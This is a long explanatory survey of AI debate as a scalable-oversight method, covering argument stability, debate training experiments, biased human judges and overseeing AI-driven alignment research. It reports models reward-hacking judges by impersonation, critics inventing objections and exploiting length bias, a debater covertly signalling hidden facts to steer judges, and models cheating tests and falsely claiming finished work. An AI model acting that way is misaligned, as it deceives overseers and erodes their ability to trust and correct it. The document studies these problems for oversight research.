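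Code falls in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that a reviewer who can't find a bug can often estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests there, which may be enough to settle whether one function works. But a pull request is correct only if every function in it works, so Alice may have a stable argument about the date check but not that the whole pull request is correct.

The opposite claim, that the code is broken, is easy to defend. Alice needs only one input on which it fails, and ρ is 1. The same asymmetry affects any claim that something harmful is absent, such as a security hole or a ruinous contract clause. Debate is well suited to showing that a flaw exists but much less suited to certifying that there are none, which is often what the user wants to know.

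A commenter's question, whether the tallest person alive is a man, is unstable for a different reason. An error of a few percentage points in how often a random man is taller than a random woman leads to a large error in the probability that the tallest person is a man. Suppose men's and women's heights follow bell curves of equal width, with four billion people of each sex. If a random man is taller than a random woman 50% of the time, the tallest person is equally likely to be a man or a woman. At 51%, the tallest person is a man about 56% of the time, and at 55%, about 75% of the time.

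This argument is unstable only near a tie, and in the real world men are taller by a wide enough margin that the answer isn't in doubt. A debater can also avoid the argument by citing records of the tallest people, so one unstable argument doesn't show that the question has no stable one.

Barnes told a commenter that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a judge gains evidence about which debater is lying while exploring the tree. For example, an argument with four steps, all necessary, has a ρ of 4, and so does a survey in which two thirds of the papers agree, however many papers there are.

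Irving added a third requirement, that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without it, theorists could produce stability artificially by encoding a question as polynomials, so that many separate sets of other values would each determine the disputed value. This would supply any amount of independent evidence, but about quantities Alice could not feasibly compute.

### From independent evidence to stability

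The 2025 version of the paper contained a theorem for turning fragile arguments into stable ones by taking majority votes among independent pieces of evidence. Its strict condition was that each piece of evidence be very likely to point to the truth even for someone who already knew how all the other pieces had turned out.

The votes took place at every level of the tree, so the amount of evidence needed multiplied with each level. With five copies at each vote and three levels, every original question would need 5³ = 125 independent pieces of evidence. Few claims outside mathematics and large experiments have close to that many.

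The 2026 revision omits the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't explain why, but a calculation shows that they could not have kept it unchanged. Suppose a pull request is correct only if all ten of its functions work, and they all do. Bob's probability for each piece of evidence is one percentage point too low. The table shows how far this can lower his probability that the whole pull request is correct.

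| Evidence for each function | If Bob treats the errors as unrelated | If Bob arranges them to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | 9.6 points | 10 points |
| Majority of five | 0.01 points | 16.7 points |
| Majority of nine | 0.00001 points | 18 points |

The original definition of stability covered only the middle column, where voting almost eliminates the error. The corrected definition also covers the last column, where voting increases the error.

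Li and colleagues' protocol gives the same result in a simpler form. If one of ten functions is broken and Alice offers one piece of evidence for each, Bob has a 1 in 10 chance of drawing the false one. If she offers five for each, she may have to lie about only three pieces out of 50, and his chance of drawing a false one falls to 6%. Adding evidence can protect a conclusion against honest, unrelated mistakes, but it can also make deliberate lies harder to find.

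To recover the benefit of voting, the rules would have to stop Bob from assuming that independent pieces of evidence fail together. Someone would then have to judge whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can do this accurately.

The evidence may not reveal a shared blind spot. If one programmer writes five sets of tests and forgets about leap years, all five will pass even if the code loses every order placed on 29 February.

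A mistake about independence can also do more harm than an ordinary lack of stability. When an honest argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it, and the user loses a correct answer. When the protocol relies on a vote among pieces of evidence that share a mistake, the vote can be wrong even though Alice reports every piece correctly, and she then wins with a false conclusion. The 2025 version of the paper acknowledged that its guarantee needed stability only for usefulness, but that anyone who used voting to create stability needed independence for safety.

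The debaters could argue about independence as a separate subclaim. That would add only about 1 to ρ, as any single indispensable premise does, so it would require little extra search. But the debate would eventually have to end in something a person can judge, such as who wrote the tests and what they had read beforehand.

### Questions that could settle the matter

Irving wanted datasets that provoke obfuscated arguments. Researchers could also use the "proof advice" problems that Pfau proposed for measuring how often debaters can find stable arguments. Each problem asks which theorem a textbook's proof relies on, and only the debaters can see the proof.

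The fundamental theorem of algebra, for example, guarantees that every polynomial equation of degree one or more has a solution among the complex numbers. One well-known proof uses Liouville's theorem, a result about smooth functions of complex numbers, and others use topology. Suppose the debaters disagree about which proof the book contains. If the book uses Liouville's theorem, the dishonest debater can present a topological proof in which every step is correct, so checking the steps won't reveal that the book uses a different proof.

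The honest debater has to appeal to taste, for example by arguing that the Liouville proof is shorter and suits the rest of the book. Pfau chose the format because it requires judgements similar to those in research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and because anyone can check the answer by opening the book. Several reasons for preferring one proof may all depend on the same guess about what the author finds natural, so there may be little independent evidence.

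These problems would test only part of Barnes's first hope. Both debaters have read the proof, so neither faces a flaw it can't locate. Testing obfuscation would need questions more like the physics puzzles, where an expert can be confident of the answer but unable to find the flaw in an argument against it.

The theory makes one measurement easier than it was in 2020. Once debaters have agreed on a rule and Alice has given her answers, ρ can be calculated. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly, ask it for the most stable argument it can find for each, and count how many arguments fall under a limit that would be practical for a developer. A low count would be hard to interpret, since a model trained to find stable arguments might find more. A high count on questions like those in real research or code review would be good evidence for the first hope, provided that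 people could also judge the leaves.

To test the second hope, researchers could put an error into one branch of a correct argument and measure how long an equally capable debater takes to find it. If debaters nearly always found such errors in one type of argument, a judge would have some reason to trust an unrefuted argument of that type. A dishonest debater with time to practise should write the errors, because they need to be as well hidden as those a liar would choose.

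## Does training lead debaters to honesty?

Even when a correct answer has a stable argument, a model still has to learn to give it. The theorems about prover-estimator debate show that honesty wins at equilibrium, when neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, but they don't show that training reaches that equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has a simple equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time, but two learners who always switch to whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move will cycle through the moves forever. Li and colleagues' protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, which should help, but a model still has to find that strategy by trial and error.

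### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Alice and Bob were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test used in earlier debate experiments, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the person at the bottom of the tree, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

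Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob trained in every iteration to lower his Brier score, the average squared gap between his probabilities and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Alice trained in every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning to earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This schedule follows the theorists' advice to update Bob more often than Alice.

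Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave every one a probability near 50%.

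Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't match what models can learn through gradient-based training. They call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". Their experiment can't support this. They list the small models, the shallow trees and the lack of any training in how to split a claim among their limitations. Alice received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, so she may have had too little training. They report in the abstract that the agents converged on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey nothing, but a model that has hardly changed hasn't converged on a strategy. Guan and Hou also describe two comparison methods, direct answering and an older form of debate, but report no results for either, so nobody can tell whether models this small could have learned the task in any format.

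The set-up also departs from the protocol. Bob is supposed to gain whatever Alice loses, but here he trained on truth labels for the subclaims, which nobody would have in a real application. He could also treat the subclaims as independent, whereas the protocol requires him to say how they depend on each other. This matters for obfuscated arguments such as the primality example, where Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false. If he gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent, he still gives the conclusion a 35% chance.

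Guan and Hou used the 2025 version of the theory, before other researchers corrected its definition of stability, and they didn't measure stability under either definition. They tried to meet the stability requirement by repeating the check on the final claim, which reduces errors in the labels but doesn't make Alice's conclusion less sensitive to errors in her subclaims. Her subclaims were often irrelevant to the conclusion, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to her.

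The experiment does show that a model must be able to write sensible subclaims before rewards can teach it to write honest ones. In line with this, Guan and Hou suggest that future work first make sure the labels are reliable, then train Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate, and only then train both debaters together.

### Training that improved the answers

Simpler forms of debate have produced better results. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of reading questions. The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

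The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had at the start. Consultants trained in the same way quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' new skills also worked on a second judge they had never trained against, while the consultants' skills transferred much less well.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn ones. The judge apparently benefited from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the training could not make the model more likely to choose the right one.

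Kenton and colleagues removed that limitation in 2026. In their experiment, Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticises her solution. A weaker Gemini model, fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether her answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. The correct answers play no part in either reward, so researchers can use them to check whether Alice's answers are improving.

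When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising but her answers eventually got worse. She had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). About 30% of the way through training, she impersonated the judge or Bob in roughly 90% of her solutions. In the debate runs, she didn't develop these tricks and her accuracy didn't decline.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
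|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| A check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. Stopping training near peak accuracy matters more, but a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

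This is the most direct evidence so far that training against an opponent can lead a model to give true answers more often. But the game is much simpler than the ones in the theorems. It has one round of criticism and no splitting into subclaims, and the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems without help.

### What the critic learns

Training did not make Bob honest. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him almost nothing, while quibbling about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers occasionally won him a few votes. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

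Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms until he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. In another experiment they describe, on easier problems, the answers became more accurate, but the critic still learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

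Kenton and colleagues also paired versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Each improved against the other at first, but neither improved consistently after about 40% of the training, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. So the game may have come close to an equilibrium, but one without honest criticism. In that case the rewards are at fault, because Bob gains nothing by admitting that Alice is right. Prover-estimator debate would give him a reason to be accurate, since he loses points for giving a probability that is too low.

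The debater model Bob improved only slowly when researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The main difficulty was not in telling right solutions from wrong ones, because Bob learned to do that when they used the correct answers to train it as a judge.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with invented objections in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their system writes mathematical proofs, and a second model, the verifier, lists the flaws in each proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, but it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and making up the reasons. They therefore trained a third model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. After they added this check to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its criticism, as rated by the checking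 model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained just as accurate.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work, and it received a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for denying one. With a lot of computation, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Human experts assessed these proofs.

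The models write a proof, a criticism of it and a criticism of that criticism, much like turns in a debate, but none gains when another loses. Each is rewarded for accuracy, measured by a standard from experts who could grade the work themselves. The result therefore supports training models to look for flaws in each other's work, but it doesn't show that competition between models can make up for a judge's lack of expertise.

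The later stages of training come closer to debate's original purpose, because no person scored the new proofs. The system criticised each proof many times, checked the criticisms, and counted the proof as fully correct if none held up. An obfuscated argument would defeat this reasoning, but here the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement. Contest proofs are unstable in the theorists' sense, yet trained critics could usually find the wrong step. This modestly supports Barnes's hope that an able opponent can find the flaws in some unstable arguments.

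### Learning what persuades the judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that learning should be at the centre of the theory of debate. Earlier work mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge will respond to every argument. It proved that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that the debater can find it. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be solving problems that are hard for every computer. AlphaFold, for example, probably predicts protein shapes well because it has learned regularities in natural proteins. If AI systems know more than people because they have learned more, a theory of supervising them has to cover learning.

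In the model, a new yes-or-no question arrives in each round. Alice gives an answer and argues for it, Bob argues against it, and the judge returns a verdict. At the start, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a set of possible judges, each of which responds to arguments differently. They never see the true answers, and verdicts don't reliably reveal them, because a badly argued debate can lead even a sound judge to the wrong conclusion. The measure of success is how many wrong answers Alice gives.

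In one example, debaters can play optimally by the usual standard and still never learn. The same question comes up in every round, and Alice can open with either of two arguments. The judge always returns the true answer after the good argument, but returns whatever answer Bob names after the bad one. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until she loses. A quarter of the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob then agrees with her, the judge returns her wrong answer, and she repeats it in every round. Averaged over her random starting choices, she makes at least 250 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

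Bob has no reason to object if he cares only about his worst case, because a perfect Alice would beat him in every round whatever he did. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest judging him by his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. He then has to object every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds there are. But to use this in training, a developer would need a way to estimate which debates Bob could have won.

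Their main result is about debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. It uses a number called the debate learning dimension. Imagine an adversary who chooses the questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, but whose verdicts must always fit at least one of the possible judges. A tree 𝒯 sets out the adversary's response to everything the debaters might do. Each path q through the tree is one possible history, and m(h, q) is the number of mistakes in that history if h gives the true answers. The dimension is

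sup over 𝒯 of min over q of max over h of m(h, q),

where h has to be consistent with the verdicts along q. The adversary picks the worst tree, the debaters pick the best path through it, and the adversary then picks the worst set of true answers that still fits. Lechner and colleagues prove that this number is exactly the best guarantee that cooperating debaters can have if they don't choose at random. If the dimension is 3, they can always keep to three mistakes, and no such strategy guarantees fewer. If it is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

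In another example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret may get half of all the questions wrong. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training agents to cooperate is promising and underexplored. But cooperating debaters already aim for the right answer, and it is unclear whether a trained model would aim for it. Developers also can't reward debaters for avoiding mistakes, because nobody sees the true answers. The example is better read as showing how much accuracy competition can lose when the debaters would have been honest anyway.

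Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. If the judge errs in k rounds and the dimension is d, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees a label after each guess, and the share of mistakes eventually falls to about the share of wrong labels. All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave out gradient descent. They describe how much any learner could learn from the judge's verdicts, and a neural network may learn far less.

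### Arguments that fall apart after a few turns

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He concluded "with high certainty" that present experiments do not yet test the conditions that matter for superintelligent systems. He gave no measurements, but experiments with short debates fit his description. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, rebuttals changed almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only after they weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. But a single good criticism may have been enough for these tasks, so the results don't prove that longer arguments would have failed.

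Protocols that split claims repeatedly need debaters who stay accurate over many levels. Suppose an honest Alice handles each level of a debate correctly 90% of the time. She gets through ten levels without an error only 35% of the time, and may lose the other debates for reasons unrelated to honesty. So when debate fails with today's models, the cause may be that they lack skills later models will have. Successes are just as hard to extrapolate, because a liar who loses track of the argument after two turns can't defend a large argument with a hidden flaw. Better models would strengthen both the honest and the dishonest side, and current tests can't show which would gain more.

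Irving also warned about weak opponents. A Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave no better results than training without a critic.

Where training ends up may also depend on where it starts. Irving hopes that training will move a model further towards good behaviour if it starts close enough, but he thinks some training methods may have no good equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues tested a bad starting point by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Alice followed the instruction at first, then learned to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. They call this a relatively mild test because the dishonesty came from a prompt, and they have not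 yet tested a model that learned to deceive during earlier training.

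## Can the judgements at the bottom be trusted?

Honest debaters can lead a person to a small question, but she may still answer it wrongly. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, hopes that every answer people rely on will trace back to something a person fully understood. The theorems assume this by defining the correct answer to the main question as whatever the full tree of the person's judgements would give. If people share a false belief that affects the tree, a perfect debate will reproduce their mistake.

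### Irving's division of the problem

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Suppose a judge gives "this function will lose an order" a 20% chance and "this function will keep every order" a 60% chance. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the figures should add up to 100%. Bob can either copy the judge's inconsistent figures or give consistent estimates and disagree with the judge about at least one claim. Steiner thought Alice would win either way, because she writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue.

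Irving replied that debate and amplification are shortcuts through a tree that people could answer in full if they had unlimited time. Safety then depends on two questions:

1. Would the full tree give a safe answer, even if small errors changed parts of it?
2. Does training for debate produce the answer of that tree, or of one of its slightly changed versions?

Completeness and soundness concern only the second question. A systematic bias can make the answer to the first question "no". For example, if every reviewer misreads the same legal phrase, the full tree will approve a ruinous contract, and so will a debate that works as intended. Irving thought better rules might compensate for some kinds of bias, and called this "a big issue".

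### Why more judges may not help

Suppose a pull request treats 2100 as a leap year. This is a bug, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Several reviewers check the code separately, and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority gets it wrong.

| Number of reviewers | Each has a 10% chance of a careless slip | 60% of people think every fourth year is a leap year |
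|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 101 | Almost never | 98% |

As the group of judges grows, their careless mistakes cancel out, but a false belief they share becomes more certain to win. Training makes this problem worse, because a dishonest Alice earns rewards whenever a debate ends on a question that people tend to get wrong, so she will learn to look for such questions.

Bob can correct this belief by quoting the rule about 400. Other biases are harder to correct by argument. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* points out that reward models trained on human ratings often give more weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user than to its factual correctness. A judge who prefers agreeable answers may not know it, and Bob can't correct that preference by quoting a reference book.

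### A rule for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looked for debate rules that would tolerate a limited number of such errors. He assumed that people answer most questions correctly but that nobody knows which ones they get wrong:

P[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Here H(x) is a person's answer to x, μ is a distribution that sets how often each question comes up, and ε is the largest share of wrong answers the designers allow for.

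Bob can then choose a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ. If a person is asked one of these questions during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any other. Irving's post states that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any such set.

For example, suppose μ covers 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's conclusion rests on a majority of 99 papers, and 66 support it, Bob would have to overrule 17 answers to reverse it, so she wins. If it rests on all 200 clauses of a contract, he needs to overrule only one. Like the newer debate protocols, this rule rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct.

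Bob's set of questions may be far too large for him to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the main question. Cliff says whether to overrule each answer as it comes up, and the designers test him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would have to plan much of his strategy before the debate began, and Irving didn't know how to let him develop it along the way.

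The choice of μ matters because people might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If half of all debates end on a question from that 1%, the judge will be wrong in that half. Developers can see which questions trained debaters send to people and measure Bob's allowance against those, but they would still be assuming that people answer nearly all of these questions correctly.

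Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment, since many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving offered two methods. Larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would show roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second method "isn't amazing". It finds roughly the largest ε that keeps the system useful, which may still be too small to account for the judges' errors.

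Dai also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on one debate. If μ covered a million questions instead of 1,000, an ε of 1% would let Bob overrule 10,000 answers, including everything people said about the 99 papers, and Alice could never win. To avoid this, designers would have to restrict μ to questions like those in the debate and estimate people's error rate for each such group of questions.

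Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that theorists need a much more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and a manipulator can push those mistakes in a chosen direction. If he is right, a debater can raise ε by flattering or hurrying the judge, so ε isn't a fixed property of the judge.

### Steering a judge with true statements

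A debater can also deliberately leave a judge with a particular impression even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, proves this using only true evidence. But she picks evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. An official who reads the debate might fire the maintenance contractor, although nobody argued about the cause of the damage.

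The paper models this with a version of doubly-efficient debate in which a random draw settles each step, using a probability that Alice states. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences between her figures and his. Alice can use that tolerance to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact by raising each probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowering it by Δ if it is false.

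How large a shift Alice can make without much changing her chance of winning depends on K, which measures how much small errors add up over the argument. Let d be 150K, rounded up. The paper proves that shifts smaller than 1/(16d) change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. It also proves that the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to learn about the fact.

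These signals are very faint. With K equal to 1, Alice can shift each probability by only about 0.04 percentage points. If the true probabilities are near 50%, the transcript needs roughly two million steps to carry one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. In ordinary language she could signal much more in a far shorter transcript, for instance by describing rusted bolts and missed inspections first.

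The theorem is about how much a transcript reveals, and the researchers did not test whether reading one changes anyone's beliefs. In the model, Alice's shifts follow the hidden fact, so a reader who decoded them would learn something true. The bridge example is more worrying because Alice could suggest neglected maintenance even if the real cause was a design fault. The paper mentions in a footnote the option of measuring how close the judge's beliefs come to those Alice wants, but it doesn't analyse this. It does prove that a guarantee of correct verdicts leaves a debater free to pursue other aims.

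As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge Alice's last W probabilities together for persistent drift, and the judge checks whether they are too high or too low on average. An Alice who shifts every probability by at least 1/(d√W) then wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest Alice with a correct answer still wins at least 60% of the time.

A window of 256 steps is long enough to catch shifts of 1/(16d), but the judge has to sample human judgements for every step in the window. With K equal to 1 and the constants in the paper, this takes about 11 billion judgements, more than 500 times as many as a dispute over a single step. Smaller shifts would still go undetected, and so would alternating shifts up and down, which cancel out in the average. The researchers say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

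### Overseeing AI systems that do alignment research

Many laboratories plan to have AI systems do much of the safety research on later systems. Each generation of AI agents would gather evidence about the next one, and people would use that evidence to decide whether to deploy it. Irving told Steiner that this use of AI particularly worried him because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work," a shared bias that makes unsafe systems look safe.

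*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Producing this estimate involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable agent.

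Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review carefully.

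Current models already make some of these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch most errors like these fairly easily.

Reviewers can reach a wrong assessment even when every paper they rely on is correct. Suppose ten papers each report an experiment that would miss a scheming agent 20% of the time. If the experiments' failures are unrelated, all ten would miss it about once in ten million times. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the experiments detect nothing if the theory is wrong. All ten would then miss a scheming agent about 10% of the time, and reviewers who treated the papers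 as independent would be far too confident.

In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because an overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

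They doubt that debate in its current form can fix this. Some subclaims will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is. Splitting the work helps only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

They also say that existing protocols can't properly recombine uncertain subclaims that depend on each other. This is slightly unfair to prover-estimator debate, where Bob's estimates can allow for all ten papers being wrong together. But if the outcome of the debate depends on whether the shared theory is right, a person has to decide that in the end. If most experts wrongly believe the theory, the protocol will reward Alice for agreeing with them.

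### Training, combining and checking judges

Optimists answer that developers can help judges do better. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, treats limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots as weaknesses that a better evaluation process could reduce. UK AISI also sees a guarantee from debate as only one part of the case for a system's safety, to be combined with tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

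Some ways of combining judges' answers work better than counting votes. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. In the leap-year example, the 40% who know the rule about 400 could persuade the rest, but they would lose a simple vote. Bowkis and colleagues list this method, along with careful selection and training of judges, as ways to improve human judgement. They call such measures "likely to be insufficient" on their own, because human judgement has limits that training can't remove.

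AI systems could also watch for bias. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes adding a third agent to the debate to flag subclaims that seem likely to exploit a known weakness in human reasoning. The agent might catch Steiner's example, since psychologists already study how wording affects people's answers. It is less likely to catch a bias that nobody has described yet.

Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others launched in 2026, plans to automate alignment research, using theory and experiments as separate filters. A false result would have to pass both, which is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but how many fewer depends on whether the filters fail independently. If a proof and an experiment rely on the same wrong definition of honesty, a false result can pass both. Resolution's founders are "not confident that automation will work in time", and expect some mistakes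 to be very hard to catch.

Earlier successes with human judges may also be a poor guide. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show simple oversight methods help people check AI output. It found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to test judges. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that experts can mark, or have people and agents work on research problems whose solutions are too recent for the model to have seen. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another to try to find. These tests would reveal biases that experts don't share or that later research has already exposed, but they would miss a mistake that every expert still makes, just as an expert marking a physics test in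 1880 would have accepted the aether as a correct answer.

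## Why laboratories, institutes and funders stayed with the agenda

The researchers who kept working on debate did not claim to have solved shared human error or most of debate's other problems. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expected good human input to be among the hardest things to secure, and they admitted that their overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still continued the work, and in 2026 several of the researchers founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on debate among other lines of research. They have explained some of their reasons publicly, but outsiders can only infer the rest.

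### One researcher at four organisations

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, where Christiano was already writing down schemes for splitting up reasoning with language models. He proposed debate there with Christiano and Amodei, hired Barnes to test it, and later moved to DeepMind. In December 2023 he left DeepMind for UK AISI, where he started in April 2024 as a research director and became chief scientist. He left the institute for family reasons and co-founded Resolution.

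Irving's collaborators link the same organisations. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who developed the newer protocols with him, was a core contributor to DeepMind's 2025 safety plan. Pfau held posts at UK AISI and New York University before co-founding Resolution. UK AISI also announced a closer research partnership with DeepMind in December 2025. Irving or one of his regular co-authors contributed to the work at DeepMind, UK AISI and Resolution, so the support of all three is weaker evidence of debate's promise than it looks.

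But Irving has not worked on debate continuously. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. By the end of his time at the institute, he spent about a fifth of his working hours on alignment. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had not fully understood the obfuscated-arguments problem until a couple of years earlier, so his persistence in the first years after 2020 can't have rested on a considered answer to it.

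### What Google DeepMind expected from debate

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called scalable oversight one of their team's three "big bets". The other two were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and testing models for dangerous capabilities. In the comments, a team member put the whole group at somewhere between 30 and 50 people.

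The team found the results of its 2024 debate experiments, by Kenton and colleagues, disappointing. In theory, hearing a debate about a hidden text should help a judge about as much as reading the text, but in the experiments it helped significantly less. The team thought this was because the models acting as judges were bad at the job, since the debaters' arguments seemed good. It planned to train models to judge more like people, and then to train the debaters.

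This diagnosis was reasonable, but it meant that the existing results were at most weak evidence against debate. Training experiments were a better test, and those published by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 showed a modest benefit.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, planned to focus their oversight research "most heavily on debate". Their reasons were that theorists can study some of debate's problems before superhuman systems exist, and that language models had become good enough for researchers to test others in practice. In their example, expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a legal contract several thousand pages long, but an AI that is good at finding flaws only has to point them to a few lines. The example leaves out the harder task of certifying that a contract has no flaws.

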